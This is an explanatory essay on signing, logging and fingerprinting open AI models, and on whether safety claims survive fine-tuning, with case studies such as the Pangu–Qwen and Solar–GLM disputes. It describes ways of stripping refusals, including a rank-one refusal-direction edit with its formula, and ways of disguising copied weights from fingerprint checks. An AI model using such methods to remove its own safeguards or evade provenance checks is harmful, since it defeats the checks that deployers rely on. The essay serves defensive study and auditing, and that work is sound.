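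Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires a signature on every package it publishes. The Python Package Index made signatures optional, but few developers used them and many couldn't be verified, so it eventually dropped them. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. If Hugging Face wants most of its models signed, it will probably have to sign them by default during upload, as Meiklejohn and colleagues recommend.

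### What a monitor of model claims could notice

Larkfield knows which models it has signed, so if it watches the log for its own name, it can spot an entry it didn't make, just as Cloudflare could have spotted Fina's certificates. The entry might come from an outsider with a stolen login or from an employee. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model as though the company had signed it. A monitor can also search for names that resemble Larkfield's, since impostors have uploaded models to Hugging Face under names like those of well-known organisations.

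A log also makes it risky to give one customer a special version of a model. If Heron version 2 has one digest in the log and a customer receives files with another, the customer's check fails. If somebody adds a second entry for the same version to make the check pass, anyone who reads the log can see both.

A public log also exposes some contradictions between claims. Suppose two evaluators test the same model on the same 500 prompts, and one reports 500 refusals while the other reports 430. A monitor can find the conflict automatically if both claims include digests of the model and the test. It can't determine which evaluator is wrong, and both may be right if the model's answers vary from run to run, but it can alert deployers that they need to ask. Similarly, if Larkfield signed one list of training datasets this year and a shorter one during a copyright case next year, it couldn't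 delete the first from the log.

A single false safety score looks like any other log entry. Cloudflare can check a logged certificate for 1.1.1.1 against its own records of what it requested, but checking whether Heron refused all 500 prompts requires repeating the test. A volunteer could do this for many public models, but if Larkfield keeps Heron's weights secret and the auditor keeps the prompts secret, only the two parties that produced the score can check it.

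The log also won't reveal tampering that happened before the signature. ByteDance fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training, according to press reports that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. A company that didn't notice such interference would sign the damaged model itself, and the log entry would look normal.

A log could help against developers that publish only their best test result. If evaluators had to log each test before starting it, a monitor could look for logged tests that have no results. This would work better for outside evaluators than for Larkfield, which could run any number of private trials before logging one.

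Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose using a Merkle tree to check claims about training data. Larkfield would hash every document in its dataset, put the hashes into a tree, and publish the root alongside Heron. Each document has only one possible place in the tree, so Larkfield can later prove that a document is there or that its place is empty, without revealing the rest of the dataset. In a test with 100 million entries, building the tree took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. If researchers discovered a poisoned web page, they could ask every developer with such a tree whether its dataset included that page.

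A developer could still build the tree from a cleaner dataset than the one it used, and Meiklejohn and colleagues say the proofs are meaningful only if someone has verified the root. Verifying it would take trusted hardware, a proof of training, or an auditor with access to the data. The proofs also cover only exact copies. If Larkfield's version of the page differed by one comma, Larkfield could truthfully prove that the original was absent.

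### Whether it is too early or too expensive

Meiklejohn and colleagues anticipate the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too quickly for anyone to deploy a solution now, and that any workable solution would cost too much.

Their measurements answer the complaint about cost, at least for signing, since anyone with the resources to train or run a large model also has the resources to sign it. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights took about 1.5 seconds. The version with 405 billion weights, whose repository holds 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent reading and hashing the files, and the signature and log entry added less than a second.

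Monitoring could cost more. Ayer's company keeps a 51-terabyte database of the certificate logs. A log of model claims would be far smaller, because there are millions of models compared with billions of certificates. The larger expense would be paying people to investigate entries and repeat safety tests. Cloudflare couldn't keep up with alerts about its own names, even though it only had to check whether it had requested each certificate.

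Meiklejohn and colleagues reply that hubs can adopt signing without waiting for training software to stabilize. This is reasonable, since a hub handles finished files, which developers can hash whatever software produced them. The counting flaw in Sigstore's library shows that the tools still have faults, but so does the web's system, where 16 authorities made logging mistakes years after Certificate Transparency began. Waiting would also leave a gap in the record, because nobody can backdate entries in an honest log. If Larkfield first logs a claim about Heron in 2028, the entry can't show what Larkfield was claiming in 2026.

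The critic's point about urgency is stronger. Researchers have found more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, and their publishers could have signed them. A signature would have helped a user who thought a model came from someone else, but not one willing to run a stranger's files. Meiklejohn and colleagues themselves warn that transparency could become a box-ticking exercise that gives false reassurance. So I'd have hubs start with integrity claims and display a safety score only if its log entry identifies the exact model and test.

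## Establishing which base model a model comes from

If researchers find poisoned pages in Heron's training data, everyone who runs a model built on Heron needs to know. The insurer runs a volunteer's compressed copy of an insurance software firm's fine-tune, so it has to trace the model back two steps to learn whether the warning applies. At each step, the uploader may have named the parent on the model's page (declared descent), a signed document may list it (recorded descent), or someone may compare the two models' weights (detected descent).

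### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face doesn't check the base-model field, and many uploaders leave it blank. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a study by Horwitz and colleagues, who found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site. Some of those blanks are correct, because a model trained from scratch has no parent. But Horwitz and colleagues had to inspect the largest families by hand to fill in missing values, and Hugging Face has asked volunteers to help correct the records.

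Other metadata fields have similar gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 317,133 language models, uploaders had left more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse empty. The researchers trained software to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With those entries filled in, they could follow 131,788 chains of reuse, up from 31,795. About 37% of the licence patterns in the completed records were incompatible, most often because someone had released a descendant of a non-commercial model for commercial use. The software predicts how someone made a model from its parent, but it does not identify the parent.

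Similar metadata is also weak evidence that one model was fine-tuned from another. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same base tend to have more similar metadata than a fine-tune and its base do.

### What a signed record adds

Software companies often publish a bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. The AI version lists a model's training datasets, software libraries and base model. A proposal in the Sigstore project, filed as issue 588, makes this the place where a derived model names its parent, and keeps three documents separate:

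- **The signature** covers only the derived model's own files. A fine-tuner may check the parent's signature before starting, but the new signature doesn't refer to it.
- **The bill of materials** lists the parent as an ancestor, for which the common formats SPDX and CycloneDX already have fields.
- **The build record** follows SLSA, a framework for documenting how someone built a piece of software. Fine-tuning counts as a build and the base model as a dependency. SLSA isn't transitive, so a valid record for the fine-tune doesn't show that the base model has one.

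*OMS model signature and other attestations*, a related proposal by ralphbean, explains why the model signature should not cover the other attestations. People keep adding attestations after a model's release, such as security scans and audits. If one signed file held them all, every addition would break the signature. But if they are separate documents, someone can delete one without breaking any signature. ralphbean proposes that deployers write a policy requiring particular attestations from particular signers. This works for a bill of materials, which a deployer knows to expect, but not for a damaging audit that the deployer has never heard of.

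The Coalition for Secure AI instead aims for what it calls signature chaining, in which anyone who modifies a model adds a signature that extends the lineage, so that deployers can verify the links between a model and its dependencies. The coalition leaves the exact format open. It also accepts that many parent models will lack the necessary attestations, in which case software should check whatever it can.

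With independent signatures, the insurer can verify the volunteer's files even if Larkfield never signed Heron. But to establish the ancestry, it has to fetch the bill of materials for each step and check the parent's signature separately. With chained signatures, software could follow the whole lineage in one pass and reject a model with a missing link. The two approaches are nearly equivalent if every bill of materials is signed and identifies the parent by its digest. A name alone is not enough, because Heron may have several versions.

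In a certificate chain, the parent signs the child's certificate, as ISRG Root X1 did for Root YR, but in both of these approaches the child model's maker names the parent. Larkfield may not even know that the child exists. The insurance software firm could falsely name Heron to borrow Larkfield's reputation, or leave out a parent whose licence forbids commercial use. The insurer would need other evidence to discover the lie.

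### How weight fingerprints work

A model's weights can provide evidence of which base model it came from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the fine-tuned model's weights still resemble those of its base, whereas two models of the same shape that started from different random numbers end up with weights that hardly resemble each other. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, released in July 2026, to detect this resemblance.

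The tool first reads the part of the model's file that lists where each matrix of weights is stored. It then downloads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, about half a million numbers, from a typical matrix. It chooses the positions by a fixed rule based on the matrix's size, layer and role, so it samples any two models of the same shape in the same places. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes without a GPU.

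modelDNA compares the sample with stored fingerprints of 37 base models, using four signals.

| Signal | What modelDNA compares |
|---|---|
| Spread | How the standard deviation of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer |
| Small vectors | The scaling factors and biases that accompany the large matrices |
| Direction | The sampled weights, position by position |
| Spectrum | The 32 largest singular values of selected matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions |

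For direction, the tool treats each sample as a long vector and computes the cosine similarity,

cos(*x*, *y*) = *x*·*y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

A statistical model turns the four signals into a probability of descent. At 0.9 or above, modelDNA reports a match. Between 0.5 and 0.9 it reports an unresolved family link, because its makers consider a false match worse than a missed one. If it can't compute a signal, it uses that signal's average value among unrelated models, which pulls the result towards "no match".

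The same samples can show which models went into a merged model, and in what proportions. Since merging is roughly a weighted average, modelDNA takes a list of candidate parents and finds the proportions, adding up to 1, that best reproduce the merged model. One publisher had mixed three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The result depends on the list including the true parents. In another case, the list left out the true parent, and the tool assigned a proportion of 0.44 to a grandparent.

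### A small test

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose publishers had documented their parents. They scored 13 true parent-child pairs and 107 false pairs. The tool picked the right parent all 13 times and reported no false matches. The lowest score for a true pair was 0.94 and the highest for a false pair was 0.66. The 0.66 score is high enough to count as suggestive, and it falls inside the band from 0.5 to 0.9 that Bin Adil and Aamir describe as empty.

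Making no errors on 107 pairs is weak evidence for a tool meant to scan millions of models. By the same calculation as for Heron's 500 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the rate of false matches is about 2.8%. Even at a rate of 1%, one comparison for each repository on Hugging Face would produce about 29,000 false matches. For the 13 true pairs, the upper bound on the rate of missed parents is about 21%. Both bounds assume independent pairs, but the test reused the same few models. Bin Adil and Aamir say the result means only "no errors at this scale".

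They left the other two models out of the score because they already expected modelDNA to perform poorly on them. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers had expanded from 32 layers to 48. The tool reported no match and noted the different layer counts. A deployer who read only the match result might have concluded that SOLAR had no known parent.

Even a correct match doesn't show which model came first, because a similarity score is the same in both directions. A transparency log would help. If Larkfield logged Heron's digest in March and the other model first appeared in June, the dates would support Larkfield's claim to have developed the parent, though a model could have existed unpublished before its first log entry.

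### Distillation and disguised weights

A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing weights can't reveal the connection. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026, and that China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. Comparing weights couldn't settle this dispute, even if every company involved published them.

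Investigators can compare outputs instead. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that requires 250 passes through each model and also works for models that share no weights. Its results are best used as leads, because models can resemble each other for reasons other than distillation, such as overlapping training data.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can also disguise its weights. Suppose a thief reorders the units in one layer of Heron and reorders the next layer's inputs to match. The model gives the same answers as before, but its weights show little resemblance to the original's when compared position by position. Reordering or rotating a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so modelDNA treats matching singular values with little direct similarity between the weights as suspicious in itself.

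In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested disguises of this kind that leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Other weight-based methods became less reliable or failed, while the score from their own method stayed the same. Their method also distinguished true descendants from distilled models. But Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints thought to be robust, and they offer no guarantee against someone willing to do extensive retraining.

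All the weight-based methods also need access to the weights. If the insurer could use its model only through an API, it would have to trust the host's claim about the base model, or a claim from someone the host had given access to the weights.

### Llama3-V and Reflection-70B

Two disputes from 2024 show that weight comparison and signed records serve different purposes. In June, investigators showed that the Llama3-V project had substantially copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In September, a developer promoted Reflection-70B as a breakthrough fine-tune until volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims were wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that both investigations depended on skilled people happening to volunteer their time.

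A signed record alone would not have exposed Llama3-V, because people who copy a model without credit have no reason to list it in a bill of materials. Once somebody had noticed the resemblance, an earlier log entry for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 would have helped establish who copied whom. For Reflection-70B, volunteers could have used a record with the base model's digest to identify exactly which files to compare, but the record could not have shown that the fine-tune was a breakthrough.

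### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was harder to resolve. On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis concluding that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, while Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which uses all of them. HonestAGI thought Huawei had converted the Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, which is called upcycling, and then continued training it.

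Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) described the method that modelDNA later adopted as its spread signal in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. In every layer, they computed the standard deviation of each of the four types of attention matrix, which control how a model relates the words in a text to one another. They adjusted these values for overall scale and correlated the resulting curves between models. For one pair of models, the correlations for the four types were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. They also found a strong resemblance between a known upcycled model and its documented parent.

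Huawei replied the next day that it had developed and trained Pangu independently and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei answered that it follows open-source licences and marks copyright in its code (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, but Huawei could have done that and still trained the weights from scratch.

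The analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* found a copy in the Wayback Machine. Both models' weights were public and the calculation was simple, so outsiders could have repeated it. It was harder to judge whether 0.927 was too high to be a coincidence, and some commenters doubted that standard deviations could show copying at all.

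Later research partly supports both sides. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found in *Who Built This Model?* that models sharing a base score high on the measure, but that scores for independently trained models overlap with those for different-sized models from the same series. The measure is therefore a crude test of relatedness, and the accusation remains plausible but unproved.

A signed bill of materials that listed no parent would only have repeated Huawei's denial. A record made during training would have been more useful. If Huawei had logged digests of its checkpoints from the beginning, an auditor could have checked that the first checkpoint contained random numbers and replayed some of the training steps. Replaying randomly chosen steps might have missed a single switch to Qwen's weights, so the auditor would also have needed to check for sudden large changes in the weights between successive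 checkpoints.

### A dispute with a training record

South Korea had a similar dispute in January 2026 that ended within days. The head of the startup Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model by the Korean company Upstage, came from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. This would have broken the rules of a government project that required companies to train from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its entire training record. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, reports that the dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification.

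The accusation rested on a cosine similarity of 0.99 between small sets of scaling factors in the two models. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the company explains why this figure was misleading. Scaling factors are mostly positive and close together, so almost any two sets point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated sets both have average *m* and standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity is about

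*m*² / (*m*² + *s*²),

which is 0.99 when *s* is a tenth of *m*. An unrelated Microsoft model, Phi, also scored 0.99 against both Solar and GLM.

Subtracting each set's average before comparing them removes this effect. The similarity between Solar and GLM then fell to about 0.01, while a known fine-tune of GLM still scored about 1.0 against its parent. Sionic AI concluded that the scaling factors, a tiny fraction of the weights, aren't enough to determine whether Solar was derived from GLM. Upstage's training record therefore mattered, because low similarity in one small part of a model doesn't prove that its developer trained the rest from scratch.

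## Whether a safety claim still holds after fine-tuning

When the insurance software firm trains Heron on past claims, it changes the weights that made Heron refuse dangerous requests. Larkfield's signed statement that Heron refused all 500 prompts is still true, but it describes a file that the firm no longer uses. Website certificates avoid this problem because a certificate authority can sign one without changing the certificates above it, so a browser can rely on all of them when it validates the path.

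In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions was enough to weaken a model's refusals (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Other researchers have since measured the effect in many more models.

### How much safety models lose

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested 213 fine-tuned adapters from Hugging Face, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

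In many categories, the average score moved towards compliance. For Qwen, some of the larger increases were in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. But on copyright, the models derived from each base became safer on average. In many categories, the standard deviation was larger than the average shift, so the average is a poor guide to how any one model changed. For example, if the average shift were 0.1 towards compliance, the standard deviation were 0.3, and the shifts followed a bell curve, about 37% of the models would have become safer.

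The sample isn't typical of what companies deploy. Seventeen of the 121 Qwen adapters come from a single account, which uploaded snapshots from several stages of its training runs. Judging by their names, some others are research models trained to refuse more or to write insecure code.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four harmless tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, with 9,000 examples per task. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer according to a judge. The table shows averages over three sets of harmful requests, and its last column shows the effect of the researchers' repair method.

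| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.21% | 39.91% | 28.44% |

Three of the five models are Qwen models, although Wang and colleagues count five model families. Those three account for most of the increase, and GLM-4-9B hardly changed.

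In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited public derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, cyber misuse, general ability and excessive refusal (turning down harmless requests). The eight Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points worse on average than Meta's instruction-trained version on harmful requests. The four Qwen derivatives scored 0.7 points better than their base on harmful requests, but 20.1 points worse on excessive refusal. An insurer might consider the extra refusals a nuisance, but they don't make the models less safe.

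One of the eight Llama models is the base model, from before Meta's instruction training, so it isn't a derivative of the safer version. Excluding it reduces the average safety loss from 4.9 points to 3.1, and the average loss on cyber misuse from 4.8 to 0.6.

The researchers also recorded whether each model's card mentioned safety. They concluded that safety notes on model cards are "a poor prior", because models both with and without such notes ranged from almost no change in safety to large losses. They had chosen mostly well-documented models, so a deployer who relies on model cards in general is unlikely to do better.

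### Results that depend on the judge

The size of these losses depends heavily on when researchers measure them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five datasets, with four LoRA settings for each combination, and tested safety after each of five passes through the data. On the four datasets with checkable answers, harmful answers generally became more common after the first pass or two and then less common again. By the end, the two models with eight billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen-3-4B was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less safe on average. Accuracy on the task was usually highest after the last pass, so a company would probably deploy that version. A researcher who stopped after one pass would report a larger safety loss.

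The judge can also label useless answers as harmful. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered dangerous requests with a single letter. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though they couldn't help anyone commit a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the same problem with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The SafeGene experiment used BoolQ and three other classification tasks, so the judge's errors could account for part of the increase there.

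Wang and colleagues also tried a second judge on Qwen2.5-7B. Its results also showed that fine-tuning had made the model less safe, with successful attacks rising from 56 to 80. But those 80 were out of 2,400 answers, or about 3%, while the main judge's rate on the full test sets was 43%. If the firm signed a claim that its model had a 3% attack success rate, the claim would mean very little unless it named the judge.

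Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict of three AI judges, which all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. When they used each judge separately, the measured effect of their repair method on safety sometimes changed from a gain to a loss. Together, the studies make it likely that fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but they don't provide a figure that a fine-tuner could subtract from Larkfield's score.

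### The case for inheriting a claim

A fine-tuner might still argue that its own changes were too small to matter. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Heron has a certain safety property.
2. The firm's model differs from Heron by no more than a stated amount.
3. A change of no more than that amount preserves the property.
4. Therefore the firm's model has the property.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Larkfield's test supports the claim about Heron only within the test's limits. A mathematical proof can establish the size of the change. The problem is the remaining premise, that a change of this size is harmless.

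### Proving that the weights changed only a little

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes a way to prove that a change stays within set limits without revealing either model's weights. If Heron's weights are *W*₀ and the firm's weights are *W*\*, the change is Δ = *W*\* − *W*₀. Larkfield and the firm each publish a commitment to their weights. A relying party or a regulator chooses a class of permitted changes, and the firm proves that Δ belongs to that class.

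A proof system provides fine-tuning integrity for that class if it has four features:

- **Completeness:** an honest firm whose change is permitted always passes.
- **Soundness:** a firm whose change isn't permitted has only a negligible chance of passing.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns only that the change is permitted.
- **Succinctness:** the proof stays short and quick to check even if the model is very large.

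The researchers built proofs for three classes. Each proof covers one block of weights, usually a matrix. The resource requirements below are for a 4,096 by 4,096 block.

| Limit | Condition on Δ | Proof size | Time to check | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | The square root of the sum of squared changes is at most ε | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s |
| Rank | Δ has rank at most *r* (here 8), like a LoRA update | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s |
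| Sparsity | At most *k* weights changed (here 100) | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s |

To check the norm of Δ, the firm gives each entry a random plus or minus sign and adds the results. It repeats this 40 times with new signs and proves that every total is below a threshold. A large Δ tends to produce large totals.

The rank proof uses the fact that a matrix of rank 8 is a sum of eight products, each of one column and one row. The firm commits to the eight column-row pairs, then turns both sides of the equation into polynomials. The verifier compares the polynomials at a random point, as in other zero-knowledge proofs.

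To prove that its weight update Δ is sparse, the firm commits to a list of the weights it changed and the size of each change. The verifier then picks a random multiplier for every weight in the model, and the firm proves that the weighted sum of Δ equals the weighted sum of the listed changes. If the firm changed a weight that isn't on the list, the two sums will almost certainly differ.

In a full trial, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, using a rank-8 adapter. Proving took 6.2 minutes on one processor core, and checking took about a hundredth of a second. All 48 adapted matrices passed a rank limit of 8 and failed a limit of 4. A model with seven billion weights would fill about 417 blocks of the size in the table. At the same speed, norm or rank proofs for all the blocks would take two to three hours on one core. These figures come from a prototype that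 simulates part of the cryptography, so a finished system could be faster or slower.

The norm test may be weaker than reported. Shang and colleagues found that it rejected 498 of 500 changes that were 1.5 times the permitted size. But with 40 totals and an error rate of 0.005, their published formula sets the threshold at

ε√(2 ln(2 × 40 / 0.005)) ≈ 4.4ε.

If a change of size 1.5ε is spread evenly over the weights, each total has a standard deviation of 1.5ε. At least one of the 40 totals would then exceed 4.4ε only about 13% of the time. The experiment may have used a stricter threshold than the formula gives, and anyone who adopts the test should check whether it did.

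### Why a small change can remove refusals

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs limit how the weights change, not how the model behaves. There is a mathematical link between the two, but it is weak. Suppose that for every prompt, changing the weights by an amount ε changes the model's output scores by at most *L*ε, for some constant *L*. Suppose also that when Heron reads a dangerous request, its best refusing word scores *m* points higher than its best complying word. The refusing word stays ahead as long as neither score moves by *m*/2 or more, so it is enough that

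*L*ε < *m*/2.

The inheritance argument would work, at least for the first word of the answer, if *L* were small enough. But *L* has to cover the worst possible change and the worst possible prompt. For a model with billions of weights, *L* is probably so large that the permitted ε would allow almost no useful fine-tuning.

Experiments also count against the argument. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7%, while a comparable model's accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Selecting the examples carefully didn't prevent this. Random examples and low-conflict examples did comparable damage, although some earlier researchers had blamed a few unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety training.

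The researchers propose that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them as a result. Signs of refusal still built up through its middle and late layers, but signs of compliance grew faster and overtook them. When the researchers swapped internal states between the aligned model and its fine-tuned version, the final layer had the largest effect on whether refusal or compliance was stronger. After fine-tuning, the final layer was 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in its weights for refusals, but only 1.2 times as sensitive for science questions.

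A rank limit has an even simpler problem. Researchers can often find a direction *v* in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. To strengthen refusals, Han and Takahashi change a weight matrix *W* by

Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*),

where λ sets the strength. An attacker can use the same formula with a minus sign to weaken refusals. Arditi and colleagues did this at full strength in 2024 and reported attack success of up to about 80% on Qwen chat models. The change to each matrix has rank one, the lowest rank that any change can have, so it would pass the rank-8 policy. It can also be small. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and *v* is a typical direction, the norm of the full-strength change is only about 1/64 of the norm of *W*.

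At equal strength, the repair and the attack have the same rank and norm, so a policy that limits only rank and norm must either allow both or block both. A sparsity limit would block the attack because the formula changes almost every entry in the matrix, but it would also block the repair.

Looking directly at the refusal direction doesn't help much either. Han and Takahashi compared this direction in each derived model and its base, and found that the change was only weakly connected to the losses they had measured. In Sushi-Coder, a derivative of Qwen3-1.7B, the direction hardly moved, yet the model scored 13.45 points worse on harmful requests.

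A proof of bounded change is still useful for checking what a fine-tuner says it did, though it doesn't show that Heron's safety score holds for the new model. If the firm claims to have trained only a rank-8 adapter, a rank proof can confirm that the final weights are consistent with that, which a hash can't do. When a model is available only through an API, the host could also use a norm proof to show that its secret weights are close to Heron's, which would be evidence of descent.

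### Making safety training last

Some methods change the original safety training so that later fine-tuning does less harm. Wang and colleagues mention two, Vaccine and Booster. Other methods change the fine-tuning itself. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA and ASAM, a training method that favours weights where small changes matter less, both reduced the early damage but protected the model less well as the amount of training data grew.

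Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested image generators, mainly versions of Stable Diffusion. They took models that other researchers had altered to stop them from producing nudity or violence, then fine-tuned those models on harmless pictures. Many of the safeguards broke down, although the pictures still looked good, so a company might not notice. The stronger safeguards usually held up better under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, while the weak ones failed either way. The benchmark gives each method a robustness score of

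1 / (1 + e^Δ*h*),

where Δ*h* is the increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning. A model that doesn't change scores 0.5.

Larkfield could use this kind of test to make a more useful claim about Heron. It could fine-tune Heron on ten public datasets, test each resulting model, and sign the ten scores along with the training settings. A fine-tuner with similar data would then have some idea of the risk. But Larkfield would not have tested the fine-tuner's own data, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that using harmless-looking data does little to prevent fine-tuning from making a model less safe.

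### Repairing and retesting the derived model

Repairing a model's safety after fine-tuning can work well. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples. They also halved attack success, without changing any weights, by starting the model's answer with a fixed, refusal-style phrase.

SafeGene packages the repair as a reusable adapter. The researchers start with a safe model and a copy they have deliberately made less safe. They train an adapter that makes the weakened copy imitate the safe model, and keep only the layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. The adapter fits any fine-tuned model with a compatible architecture. One number per layer sets its strength, and a few examples are enough to adjust these numbers. Across the five models, the adapter reduced average attack success, the share of harmful requests that drew answers the judge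 rated harmful, from 39.91% to 28.44%, below the rate before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%.

The patch from Han and Takahashi needs no training on the derived model. On the Llama models, it improved the safety score by 8.5 points, but the average over all four areas rose by only 2.3, and three of the eight models became worse overall. On four derivatives of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points while the score for excessive refusal worsened by 7.6. A signed statement that a fine-tuner applied the patch would therefore be a provenance claim, and the relying party would still need to check whether the patch worked. Han and Takahashi call for tests with and without the patch for releases where compliance matters.

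The most direct solution is to test every derived model. A run of 500 prompts with no failures would support the same 0.6% bound as it did for Heron, under the same conditions. For a model of this size, the test costs far less than the fine-tuning. The firm can then sign its own property claim, with the digest of the file it tested.

That claim should also name the judge and report how many answers made no sense, since a model that answers everything with "B" can look either safe or dangerous. It should include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. Han and Takahashi ran all their tests with one system prompt, which told the models to refuse unsafe requests, so a deployer with different instructions might see different results. The firm should also test the model on harmless requests, because a repaired model may have become safer by refusing too much.

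Testing millions of models this way would still be expensive, so Yoshida and colleagues looked for a quick check. They trained an extra adapter that gets a fine-tuned model to describe how its safety has changed. For new Qwen models and familiar categories of harm, the description gave the right direction of change (safer, riskier or unchanged) 72.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common answer. For new Gemma models and new categories, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%. A hub might use such reports to decide which models to test first, but they are far too unreliable to sign as safety claims.

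### Which claims pass to which derived models

How much of Larkfield's attestation survives depends on the kind of claim and on how someone made the new model.

| Derived model | Heron's digest | Heron's training history | Heron's safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Still matches the base file | Passes, with the adapter's training added | Does not pass while the adapter is attached |
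| Full fine-tune | Does not match | Passes, with the fine-tuning added | Does not pass |
| Quantized copy | Does not match, but others may be able to repeat the conversion | Passes, with the conversion added | Does not pass, but may be a fair guide |
| Merge | Does not match | Passes, along with every other parent's history | Does not pass, even if every parent has the same score |
| Distilled model | Does not match | Remains a fact about the teacher only | Does not pass |

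If Larkfield trained Heron on certain data, that remains true of any model fine-tuned from Heron, because later training doesn't change what was used earlier. But a claim that some data was left out can become false for a later model. If Larkfield truthfully signs that it trained Heron on no medical records, the insurance software firm can still add some when it trains its own model. A merged model was trained on no medical records only if none were used to train any of its parents or in any later training.

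Fine-tuning is easiest to reverse when it uses an adapter. If the insurer removes the adapter, the insurer is running Heron's original weights again, and Larkfield's score applies. With the adapter attached, the insurer needs a test of that exact combination, so the claim should include the digests of both the weights and the adapter.

A quantized copy is harder to classify. Rounding changes almost every weight, so a proof that the change is low-rank or sparse won't normally work, though a proof that bounds its norm might. There is no particular reason to expect the rounding errors to align with the directions that control refusals, so the copy will probably behave more like its parent than a fine-tuned model would. That gives some support for auditing a quantized copy in place of the full model. But an attacker could in principle prepare weights that behave well until someone rounds them,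 and testing the copy itself takes little compute. If the conversion follows a fixed rule, anyone with the original file can repeat it and compare digests. A match would at least show that whoever made the copy changed nothing else.

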